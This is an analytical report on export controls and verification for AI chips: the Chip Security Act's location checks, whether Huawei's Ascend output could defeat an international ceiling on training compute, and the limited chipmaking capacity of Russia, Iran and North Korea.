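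Official expectations are modest. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) predicts that the Act would lead Commerce to deny more export licences, but that very few additional people or companies would face penalties. It estimates that the Act would cost the government $12 million through 2031, mostly for ten extra staff. This excludes what licensed exporters would spend on the mechanisms. The government's cost is small next to the $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware that one group of defendants allegedly smuggled to China, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*.

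Nvidia has started tracking chips without waiting for a law to require it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 processors so far. Epoch's figures imply that Nvidia will have made over 10 million chips in 2025 and 2026, so the software covers only about 1% of that total.

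### Licensing exports more finely

When Commerce can't tell honest buyers from smugglers, it tends to restrict whole countries. The Standard reports that in November 2026 Commerce said it would limit shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Nvidia has similarly cut its list of authorised buyers in Asia by more than half, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Tom's Hardware.

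Location checks could make such broad restrictions less necessary. Huizenga's amendment would let Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies, and calls for it to recommend where it could relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms. An earlier version, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), described the benefits more optimistically, as "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. Neither version guarantees buyers anything in return for accepting the checks.

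Location checks also cannot stop Chinese companies from renting chips in foreign data centres, which many do instead of smuggling them. A rented chip in Malaysia passes the check because it is where its owner declared it to be. Commerce issued an interim rule on remote access in November 2026, and enforcing it depends on knowing who the customer is or on usage reporting. Since the limits on Southeast Asia are a response to renting as well as smuggling, Commerce might well have imposed them even if every chip in the region had reported its location.

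### Testing features before an agreement exists

Supporters of unilateral features can also argue that a later agreement with China would benefit from already tested equipment. The Act would require Commerce to estimate what it would cost to tamper with the mechanisms at scale, which treaty negotiators would very much want to know. It would also allow Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman thinks this record should be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty.

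But the features the Act would test would not provide most of what a treaty needs. A limit on large training runs requires evidence of what chips are doing. The marked-up 2025 draft includes workload verification among the methods Commerce might study, but the June 2026 text does not. Chinese negotiators would also want evidence about American data centres, which the Act exempts, so the system would have been used only on chips outside the United States.

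Unilateral features may also make an agreement harder to reach. China has already alleged that Nvidia's H20 chip contains a back door, and a law written to keep chips out of China gives Beijing another reason to distrust similar technology in a treaty. Experience with location checks is probably still worth having, but it would do little to persuade China.

### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025, Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could use them too. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) notes that the bill did not mandate kill switches. Audits and company statements, two of the permitted methods, add no code to the chip. Location software adds code that an attacker might exploit, but it is much narrower than a remote off switch.

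Foreign buyers that accept location reporting may still reasonably worry that Nvidia, which signs the firmware, will later add a more intrusive function under pressure from Washington. The Act does not rule this out.

Nvidia's industry group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, made a different objection in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. His account alone would not settle the matter, because he is a cosponsor of the bill and had nothing in writing. Fleet Intelligence is better evidence, because Nvidia now relies on it for government audits. But "untested" is still partly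 true, because software that works for a cooperative data centre could fail against a smuggler with physical control of the chip.

Huang's main argument is that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow, improve its chips and set standards. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, calls this the strongest argument against the restrictions. In reply, supporters of the restrictions cite earlier testimony that export controls have slowed China's progress on AI chips.

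This argument is mostly about sales bans, such as the AI Overwatch Act, which would block chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell from going to China for at least 18 months. Location checks affect Huawei's home market only by reducing smuggling. If the checks worked, more Chinese companies would want Ascend chips, but Huawei can't fill the orders it already has. It could charge more and invest the money in new capacity. For a year or two, though, China would probably lose more compute in smuggled chips than it gained from Huawei.

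### Could Huawei supply buyers who refuse the features?

Governance features on Western chips might give Huawei a selling point outside China. A government or cloud company that disliked American tracking could not avoid it by switching from Nvidia to AMD, because the same rules would cover both. It would have to buy Chinese chips, find older Western ones already abroad, or wait.

The known plans have been small. In May 2025, for example, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but her office soon withdrew the statement. Huawei could spare that many, since they are only 0.2% of Epoch's estimate of its 2026 output. If they performed like Huawei's average 2026 chip, they would equal about 1,800 H100e, or fewer than 500 of the chips Nvidia makes that year. A deal of this size might help Huawei win attention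 and train local engineers, but it would hardly affect Nvidia's sales.

Replacing even a small part of those sales would be much harder. If buyers of 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output wanted Ascend chips instead, Huawei would have to supply about 230,000 H100e, more than a quarter of its total output. Its customers in China are already waiting for their orders. Beijing could put foreign customers first for political reasons, but each exported chip would leave one fewer for Chinese labs, which Washington would see as having some benefit.

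The shortage should last for some years. Epoch estimates that Huawei's output in 2028, counting only chips with Chinese HBM, would replace only about 1% of Nvidia's. In Epoch's optimistic calculation for 2030, Huawei could supply many Chinese buyers and still export chips in substantial numbers. The claim that governance features drive customers to Huawei is therefore weak for now, but it could become strong around the end of the decade.

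Foreign buyers also have reason to hesitate before switching to Ascend chips, because immature software still makes it hard to train models on them. Customers that mostly want to run finished models would lose less by switching.

Under the Act, the Commerce Department would assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year and could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies. It would first have to conclude that waiving them would serve national security better than keeping them, and that its existing powers had not dealt with the volume of foreign chips that the rules don't cover. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

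The 2025 draft named one of those powers, a foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. Such a rule has little effect on sales inside China. It could matter more to a Malaysian data centre that wanted both Ascend and Nvidia chips, because Washington could refuse to license the Nvidia ones.

### Which aims partial coverage serves

Governing only Western-designed chips is most useful for enforcing export controls, because those are the chips officials want to find. A working location check would make large-scale smuggling riskier even if Huawei never cooperated. It would still be useful if only some exported chips had it, provided that the Commerce Department chose the countries and buyers where diversion was most likely.

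Governing only Western-designed chips could also work for domestic regulation, since American data centres hold few if any Ascend chips. But Congress would need a different law for that, because the Chip Security Act covers only exported chips.

The case is much weaker if the aim is to limit how much AI compute China has. Features on Western-designed chips can reduce the supply China gets through smuggling, and better knowledge of customers can reduce the supply it rents. Neither affects Chinese-designed chips or what Beijing does with them. An agreed limit on training runs has the same problem, because China could report every Nvidia chip it owns and still train a model above the limit on Ascend chips that lack the agreed features.

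## Would leaving Chinese chips out defeat a US–China limit on compute?

The answer depends on what the agreement limits. If it fixed a ratio between American and Chinese compute, uncounted Ascend chips would shift the balance somewhat, but the United States would stay far ahead. If it capped the size of training runs, the uncounted chips would defeat it once China had enough of them working together to exceed the cap. On paper, one year of Huawei's output is enough to exceed every such cap in the main published proposals.

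### Fixing a ratio

Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share includes the chips it makes for itself.

Suppose the two governments agreed to keep new compute at seven to one in America's favor, and the American side took all 23 million H100e that Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2026. China could then add 3.3 million. If Huawei's 880,000 H100e didn't count toward the limit, China could add 4.2 million, and the actual ratio would be about 5.5 to one.

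This shift is bigger than "a few per cent" suggests, because Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's but more than a quarter of China's allowance in this example. Under an agreement for equal compute, the same chips would give China an extra 4%.

Negotiators could solve most of the problem by subtracting an estimate of Ascend output from China's allowance. If the estimate were 20% too low, the ratio would fall from 7 to about 6.6, which seems too small a change to justify a diplomatic crisis.

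Researchers have mostly proposed absolute limits, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and ways to verify them. Four specify thresholds, all of which are absolute amounts of computation or processing speed.

### Putting a ceiling on training runs

Under an absolute ceiling, what matters is how many chips one forbidden run needs. An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If a training run uses 40% of that speed and lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each H100 contributes:

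989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.4 × 10^21 operations

As of July 2026, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (September 2025) cites the same figure. A run of that size needs about 146,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and Huawei's 2026 output is six times that.

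Developers rarely publish these numbers, but larger runs have probably taken place since Grok 4, because Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year. One year of such growth from Grok 4 would give a run of 2.5 × 10^27 operations, which would need about 730,000 H100e. Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for one run of that size, instead of six of Grok 4's size.

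Chips spread across dozens of buyers can't easily be combined for one training run, so a single large site is a better test than national output. DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia is the obvious example. Its 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would equal about 80,000 H100s and could do roughly 2.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. They would need about six months to match the compute used to train Grok 4.

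DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, and the site might not begin even partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek wants the chips for inference (running finished models for users) and does not currently plan to train models on them. A treaty could not rely on that, because the same chips can also train models and DeepSeek could change its plans.

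A site of comparable size is already running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre elsewhere in Inner Mongolia has held Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs equivalent to 81,000 H100e since August 2026. Epoch expects the site to reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, close to what a Grok 4-sized run needs. Satellite images can't show whether Huawei has connected the buildings into one cluster.

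DeepSeek's site may also grow, since the 160,000 chips would fill only part of a campus of about one gigawatt. Epoch's figures for the next Horinger building imply that each 950DT needs a little under 1.8 kilowatts. With some power set aside for cooling, a gigawatt could run around half a million of these chips, which could do 8 or 9 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

The ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten collect range over a factor of a thousand:

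| Ceiling on one run | Proposal | H100e needed for 100 days | Time at DeepSeek's planned site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 9 hours |
| 10^25 operations | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 4 days |
| 10^27 operations | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 290,000 | 1 year |

Reaching a 10^27-operation ceiling would require a third of Huawei's 2026 output in one place, or a smaller cluster running for longer. The lower ceilings could be reached with a system that fits in a single machine room. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, could just about reach 10^24 operations in 100 days. Its successor, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, has 8,192 Ascend 950DTs and takes up about 1,000 square metres, according to Tom's Hardware. One SuperPoD could perform 1.4 × 10^25 operations in the same time.

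Miotti and colleagues also propose limiting processing speed to 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^20. Epoch estimates that Horinger can perform 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second, which is above both limits. In 16-bit operations, its speed would be about 8 × 10^19, below Aguirre's limit. A treaty would have to specify the number format, or the two sides could disagree in good faith about whether a site was legal.

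### How well Ascend chips train

An Ascend trains less efficiently than an H100 of the same rated speed, partly because its software is immature, as DeepSeek's failed R2 run suggests. The arithmetic so far doesn't account for this difference.

The best evidence that Chinese chips can nevertheless do large runs comes from the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checks whether this is plausible. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. The standard estimate multiplies the active parameters by the number of training tokens and by six:

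6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

This puts LongCat right at Al Ramiah and colleagues' ceiling and at ten times the ceiling of Scher and colleagues. If Meituan's account is true, a Chinese company has already used Chinese chips for a training run that some of these treaties would forbid.

Nobody has independently verified Meituan's account, but Cunningham finds it consistent. Meituan said that its chips had less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950 and points to the older 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of these chips would need about 33 days for the training run. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how much time it lost to failures. LongCat performs below the leading models.

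Cunningham's assumptions make the DeepSeek calculation more realistic. One is that Ascend chips run at 30% of their peak speed during training, the figure Huawei reported for a well-tuned run on about 6,000 of them. Another is that failures, restarts and delays take up 25% to 60% of the elapsed time. Under these assumptions, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to do 2.4 × 10^25 operations.

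At the same rate, DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would do about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 100 days instead of 2.7 × 10^26. The low end of Cunningham's range gives 5 × 10^25. Both figures could be too high, because a cluster three times as large has more parts that can fail and delay the rest.

The discount matters most for the largest runs. With it, a Grok 4-sized run would need about 510,000 Ascends for 100 days. Half of Huawei's 2026 output is the Ascend 950PR, which has slow memory. Training depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed, so the 950PR might be better at training than its intended use suggests, but it seems safer to leave it out of the count. The other 750,000 chips would be enough for one Grok 4-sized run, compared with six in the paper calculation.

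The network's effect on performance is also uncertain. Epoch AI points out that Huawei cannot give every chip in an 8,192-chip SuperPoD a full-speed connection to every other chip. Performance therefore depends on which chips need to exchange data and how well the software assigns work to chips. Huawei does not publish measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

Some of these weaknesses will probably shrink. Unlike earlier Ascends, the Ascend 950 has hardware support for the programming model behind Nvidia's CUDA. The more work Chinese labs run on Ascend, the more faults they will find for Huawei to fix, but Epoch thinks this process is just beginning and that Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's.

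Ascend chips are already more useful for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main run. Tom's Hardware reports that a group including Huawei says it retrained all the parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10^23 operations. A thousand 910Cs could reach that in about four days at 40% utilisation. They would take around ten days at the rate Cunningham gives for the 950DT, which Cunningham thinks trains about as fast as the 910C.

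### Inference demand and preparatory work

Chinese companies also need their Ascend chips to serve customers. A lab that diverted half a million chips from inference for 100 days would lose a lot of revenue, and its users would notice. At Cunningham's rate, a training run of 10^25 operations would need only about 10,000 chips, less than 1% of Huawei's 2026 output. Inference demand therefore gives labs some reason not to break a high compute ceiling, but almost no reason not to break a low one.

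Cunningham also notes that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a lab uses to develop a model. The rest goes on experiments, smaller test models and post-training. Most experiments would be small enough to stay below the ceiling, so a lab could do them legally on declared Nvidia chips. It would then need only enough Ascends for the one run that broke the agreement, rather than five times as many.

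A more practical obstacle is that China's domestic chips belong to many developers. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that this fragmentation and frequent defects made large-scale training much harder, though not impossible. Sites such as Horinger reduce the fragmentation by putting tens of thousands of chips under one owner.

### What China's installed compute consists of

An agreement limited to Western-designed chips would still cover a lot of what China uses. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

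| Source | H100e | Share | Could a Western-only regime reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 36% | Yes, through the data centre's owner |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 32% | No |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 16% | Only with help from China |
| Smuggled foreign chips | 452,000 | 16% | Only with help from China |

About half the compute physically inside China is foreign-designed, but this estimate is rough because the amount of smuggling is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If these figures replace ChinaTalk's, the foreign-designed share is between 45% and 70%.

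These chips would not be easy to govern, even though foreign companies designed them. Nearly half of the legally bought compute comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold before any law required governance features. Even if a feature needed only a firmware update, Chinese owners would have to install Nvidia's code on chips that Beijing has alleged contain a back door. Owners of smuggled chips would first have to admit that they had them.

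Rented chips are much easier to bring under a limit, because they are in other countries and belong to companies that need American hardware. They also complicate a limit set as a ratio, because counting the chips a Chinese lab rents in Malaysia towards China's total would affect the ratio slightly more than counting Huawei's whole 2026 output. Distance seems unlikely to prevent Chinese firms from using rented chips for large training runs, since the heavy traffic in a run stays inside the data centre. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because of the delay in communicating over long distances.

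The domestic share is rising. Chinese suppliers had 41% of the country's AI server market in 2025 and Nvidia had 55%, according to Tom's Hardware. By the end of that year, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). If all Chinese designers add about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, domestic chips would make up over two-thirds of the compute inside China, excluding Nvidia's sales and smuggled chips that year.

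US chip exports could bring the Chinese-made share of China's compute back down. CFR calculates that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. If those chips had governance features, most of China's compute might be governed. But a lab planning a forbidden run needs only enough ungoverned chips for that run. Selling H200s to China would not remove any Huawei Ascends, and might free some for such a run if the H200s took over their inference work.

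### How the answer changes by 2028 and 2030

| Huawei's annual output | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 880,000 | about 1 million | 12 to 18 million |
| Compared with Nvidia | under 4% | about 1% | 12% to 18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |
| Grok 4-sized runs possible in 100 days, on paper | 6 | 7 | 80 to 120 |

The 2028 figure counts only chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the 2030 figure is Epoch's optimistic calculation.

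Under a ratio, leaving Ascend chips out becomes easier to tolerate until 2028 because Nvidia's output grows much faster than Huawei's. It might still be tolerable in 2030. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If Nvidia kept up that pace from 2028 to 2030, Huawei's 2030 output would be only 2% or 3% of Nvidia's. If Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028, that percentage would be several times higher.

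A fixed ceiling gets harder to enforce every year. Even at Cunningham's lower efficiency figure, a small part of Huawei's projected 2030 output would be enough to exceed 10^27 operations. A violator could also use older chips, since chips last several years.

An agreement meant to prevent dangerous capabilities would probably have to lower its compute ceiling over time. Koopmanschap and Barten expect ceilings to fall because better algorithms reduce the compute a given capability needs. If a ceiling instead started at Grok 4's size and rose with the largest models, at fivefold growth a year, it would reach about 6 × 10^28 operations by mid-2028. A single run above it would need some 18 million H100e, and Huawei would be far short of that number.

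Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, may have reached the frontier with relatively little compute. Western commentators have called it a frontier-class model, and Cunningham estimates that its main training run took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, a twentieth of Grok 4's. The estimate is rough because Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much data it used. At Cunningham's rate, DeepSeek's planned site could repeat the run in about 15 days.

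### Would Washington accept the gap?

China's shortage of compute is the main argument for leaving Ascend chips out for now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using 1.74 million H100e in December 2025, almost as much as ChinaTalk counts in all of China. Epoch estimates that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. CFR expects the shortage to worsen as China's demand for compute rises.

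An agreement on Western-designed chips could also start without waiting for Huawei to design anything. If the ceiling is 10^27 operations, the argument for leaving Chinese chips out is reasonable for a year or two. At Cunningham's rate, a run of that size would take about a million Ascends running for 100 days, which is more than Huawei makes in 2026 if the 950PRs don't count. A Chinese lab could reach 10^27 by running for longer or adding chips from earlier years, but the effort would be huge and conspicuous.

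American officials would have good reason to reject the exemption anyway. With it, the limit would cover nearly all the compute that American labs use but leave Chinese labs a legal way around the ceiling. Chinese labs train mostly on Nvidia chips today because the software is better. If only Ascend chips could legally do the largest runs, those labs would have a strong reason to use them despite the worse software, and Beijing would have a reason to reserve chips for them. Estimates based on the labs' current chip use therefore understate the risk.

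No administration has yet had to defend such a treaty, so we can only guess how Washington would receive it. But Congress seems unlikely to approve a limit that exempts Huawei, given that the Chip Security Act passed a House committee unopposed. The exemption is also open to a technical objection, because Koopmanschap and Barten's principle requires an agreement to control any capacity large enough to violate it.

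For a ceiling of 10^25 or below, the objection already seems decisive. For 10^27, the two sides could compromise by declaring and monitoring large Ascend sites without changing the chips. Sites with hundreds of thousands of accelerators are hard to hide. A ceiling of 10^24 would need much closer control, because a Chinese lab could exceed it with 16 racks.

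## Do Russia, Iran and North Korea make AI chips that matter?

Russia, Iran and North Korea almost certainly do not make AI chips that matter. Russia's best mass-production process is mid-2000s technology, and there is no public sign that Iran or North Korea makes AI accelerators. These states matter because they can get chips from elsewhere. In a single advertisement in October 2026, a Chinese reseller offered Russian buyers more AI compute than 200,000 Russian-made chips would provide.

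### What Russia can fabricate

Chipmakers label each generation of their process in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits. SMIC makes Ascend dies on a 7 nm process. Ukrainska Pravda's *Leap into past* (2024) reports that Mikron, Russia's leading chipmaker, was working at 180 to 90 nm, with products including chips for transport cards and internet equipment. EurAsian Times' *Russia’s Achieves Big Breakthrough In Microchip Manufacturing; Seemingly Unimpressive But Strategically Vital* reports that Mikron qualified a 65 nm process in 2020, but that its output is uncertain. The Russian government's deadline for mass production at 65 nm was 2028, but Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* gives 2030, so the date has probably slipped.

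Russian designers used to have TSMC make their best processors, including the Elbrus line from the Moscow company MCST and the rival Baikal line. 3DTested's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030* recounts that they lost that option after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, when Taiwan restricted exports of more advanced chips to Russia. Elbrus and Baikal are general-purpose processors, so the cutoff directly reduced Russia's AI compute only slightly. But it also affects any Russian accelerator that needs a modern factory. Module, another Moscow company, designs small neural processors called NeuroMatrix for jobs such as image and signal processing. The recent ones need a 28 nm process that Russia doesn't have, and it is unclear how many Module has been able to make since 2022.

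MCST hopes that the first Russian 28 nm factories will open between 2028 and 2030, according to Notebookcheck. They would probably need foreign machines, because the state's $2.54 billion toolmaking programme aims only for 65 or 90 nm lithography by 2030 (3DTested's *Russia to spend $2.54 billion on its own chipmaking tools industry*). The Zelenograd Nanotechnology Center has started selling a 350 nm lithography machine and plans to produce a 130 nm one from 2027 (www1.ru's *Domestic Lithographer Goes into Production* (2026)). Russian chipmakers have also reportedly imported obsolete ASML machines from China (Heise's *Chip production*).

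A separate Russian roadmap would go straight to extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Its first machine, due by 2028, would work at 40 nm and expose an area of at most 3 by 3 millimetres at a time, according to 3DTested's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*. An accelerator die of 800 square millimetres would need about 90 such exposures, all precisely aligned. Digitimes reports that the stage meant to reach below 10 nm is scheduled for 2033 to 2036. Even if Russia kept to that schedule, it would only then approach the density at which SMIC already makes Ascend chips.

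In June 2026 Sber, Russia's largest bank and the developer of the GigaChat model, presented a prototype processor that calculates with light. Xinhua's *Sberbank unveils Russia's first optical computing processor for AI* (2026) reports a speed of over one billion "matrix multiplication operations" a second but doesn't give the size of the matrices. At that rate, the prototype would match an H100 if each operation multiplied a list of numbers by a matrix of about 700 by 700. If Sber was counting individual multiplications, the prototype is about a million times slower than an H100.

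The Russian government seems to agree that it has no domestic alternative. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI hardware in trusted systems for state agencies and critical infrastructure. CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026) attributes the proposal to the lack of Russian graphics processors. The proposal is better evidence than any roadmap, since Moscow would surely prefer a Russian chip for such systems if one existed.

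### How many Russian chips would equal 1,000 H100s?

No Russian company makes a data-centre accelerator at 90 nm, so any comparison has to start from an older foreign chip. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, a graphics card from 2006, used a 90 nm chip that could do about 346 billion operations a second. An H100 can do 989 trillion:

989 × 10^12 ÷ (346 × 10^9) ≈ 2,900

Matching 1,000 H100s would therefore take about 2.9 million of these chips. At 155 watts per card, they would draw around 440 megawatts, compared with 0.7 megawatts for the H100s.

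That is too pessimistic, because Nvidia designed the 8800 for graphics and 32-bit numbers. A 90 nm chip designed for AI would do better. Suppose it was as large as an H100 and used its transistors equally well. It would have about a seventieth as many transistors, and it might run at a third of the clock speed. Matching one H100 would then take about 210 such chips, and matching 1,000 H100s would take 210,000. Even at 100 watts each, those chips would need 21 megawatts. A state could supply that much power, but it would have to pay for 30 times as much electricity as a competitor with 1,000 H100s.

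Memory is a bigger problem. Mikron's first commercial 90 nm product was a memory chip that holds 16 mebibits, or about 2 megabytes, according to Zeptobars' *Mikron 1663RU1* (2015). Matching the 80 gigabytes in one H100 would take about 38,000 of these chips, and matching all 1,000 H100s would take 38 million. Russia could import ordinary memory instead, but dividing the same total among the 210,000 processors would give each only about 0.4 gigabytes. A model that fits on two H100s would be spread over more than 400 processors, which would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

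Huawei makes the equivalent of 1,000 H100s about every ten hours, on Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

### Where Russia's AI compute comes from

Before the 2022 sanctions, Russian companies could buy Nvidia chips openly. Yandex, the search company, had built three supercomputers with a total of about 3,800 Nvidia A100s, nominally equal to about 1,200 H100e. Sber also built machines with Nvidia chips.

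Their purchases since then are much harder to trace. Tom's Hardware describes Sber's current infrastructure as a mix of stockpiled Western chips, Chinese alternatives and uncompetitive Russian hardware. In January 2026 Sber paid about $356 million for 41.9% of Element, the Russian chipmaking group that includes Mikron, but Element mostly makes parts for defence and industry.

Artem Karanovich of T1, a Russian IT group, estimates the country's AI-accelerator market at 257.6 billion roubles (about $3.4 billion), according to Рамблер's *Российские разработчики нейросетей готовы перейти на китайские чипы*. That would buy 85,000 Nvidia chips at $40,000 each. Russia seems unlikely to buy that many in a year, so the figure may include servers or purchases over several years.

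Smuggled Western chips probably matter more than anything Russia makes. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, published in November 2026, examines Runli Tech, a reseller in Foshan, China, that advertises restricted Nvidia chips on a Russian-language Telegram channel. On 12 October, Runli said it was selling 80 servers with Nvidia B300 chips, which it planned to ship from Malaysia to Hong Kong and then to Russia or elsewhere. At eight chips per server, that would be 640 chips, or about 1,450 H100e.

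The advertisement doesn't prove that Runli delivered the servers, or even had them. But WireScreen also found trade records of Runli shipping semiconductors and servers to Russian companies in the past three years. Smugglers may now have more chips available to them in Hong Kong. CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026) reports that hundreds of thousands of H200s are stuck there because Beijing won't let them into mainland China. If there are 200,000 of them and 1% ended up in Russia, Russia would gain about 2,000 H100e.

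Companies can also rent compute abroad, which avoids the need to import chips. A US rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that gives companies from embargoed countries remote access to more than a set amount of compute. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s and lists Russia, Iran and North Korea among the embargoed countries. Smaller rentals fall outside this rule, though other sanctions may still cover them. There seems to be no estimate of how much compute Russian companies rent abroad, so renting could be a minor source or a major one.

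More chips would not necessarily make Russia a leading AI developer. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's weak position in AI on weak property rights, sanctions and the emigration of specialists, and describes models such as GigaChat as niche products, mainly for the state sector. This is a good reason not to expect a Russian rival to OpenAI, but if an agreement set a low ceiling on training runs, a much weaker developer could still exceed it.

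### Iran and North Korea

Evidence about Iran is thin. Its government wants Iran to be among the world's ten leading countries in AI, but there is no good public evidence of an Iranian factory that could make an accelerator. In 2021 Iran unveiled a supercomputer called Simorgh, with a reported speed of 0.56 petaflops. If that figure is for the usual 64-bit arithmetic, fewer than ten H100s could match it. Iran has also obtained foreign processors despite sanctions. In 2007 an Iranian research centre announced a supercomputer with 216 AMD processors. We can't infer much from either machine about what Iran has now.

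Sanctions helped Iranian start-ups in the 2010s by keeping foreign competitors out, but Kiselev says members of the elite then seized the successful companies and many entrepreneurs gave up. Large purchases of AI chips therefore seem more likely to come from the state than from private buyers, and state purchases would be harder for outsiders to see.

North Korea has a known chip factory. NTI's *Pyongyang Semiconductor Factory* says the plant opened as a prototype line in 1987, with help from the United Nations Development Program, and began regular production in 1989. US and South Korean government sources say it makes electronic components for missiles. Its current process is unclear, but nothing suggests it could make a modern accelerator. In 2024 South Korea's spy agency said North Korean hackers had stolen designs and photos of facilities from two chip companies, possibly to help start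 domestic production (NK News). The designs would be of little use without the machines to make the chips.

North Korea has worked on AI for decades. Kim (2024), in *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*, dates its Eunbyul program to 1998. Its recent research appears to use consumer hardware. *South Korean Report*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle of a Seoul institute's report, says researchers used Nvidia "RTX 2700" graphics cards for work on facial recognition and voice synthesis. Nvidia has no such model, so this is probably a mistake for the RTX 2070, which has a tenth of an H100's memory.

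Daily NK's *North Korea smuggles high-end computers and GPUs from China* (2026) reports larger imports, many of them powerful computers for state organisations. The report relies on one unnamed source in China and gives no chip models, so it can't be used to estimate compute. The evidence that North Korea can buy foreign electronics in general is firmer. *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components*, by CAR, whose investigators track weapons parts, found many recently made foreign components in a North Korean missile. A network that can supply missile factories could probably also bring in a few AI servers.

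For now, North Korea's main uses of AI may not need many chips. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) describes AI as a way to expand the country's hacking and its schemes to place IT workers in foreign companies. North Korea can do much of this with models trained by others.

### Are Chinese accelerators reaching Russia?

Some Chinese AI chips are reaching Russia, though the quantities look small and the sellers rarely name the chips. The clearest case is VTB, a large Russian bank, which is piloting a cluster of graphics processors from Chinese suppliers. 24tv.ua's *Даже чипы заменили на китайские* quotes VTB's Vadim Kulik as saying that the processors work well without major changes, but that importing Chinese technology on an industrial scale is difficult.

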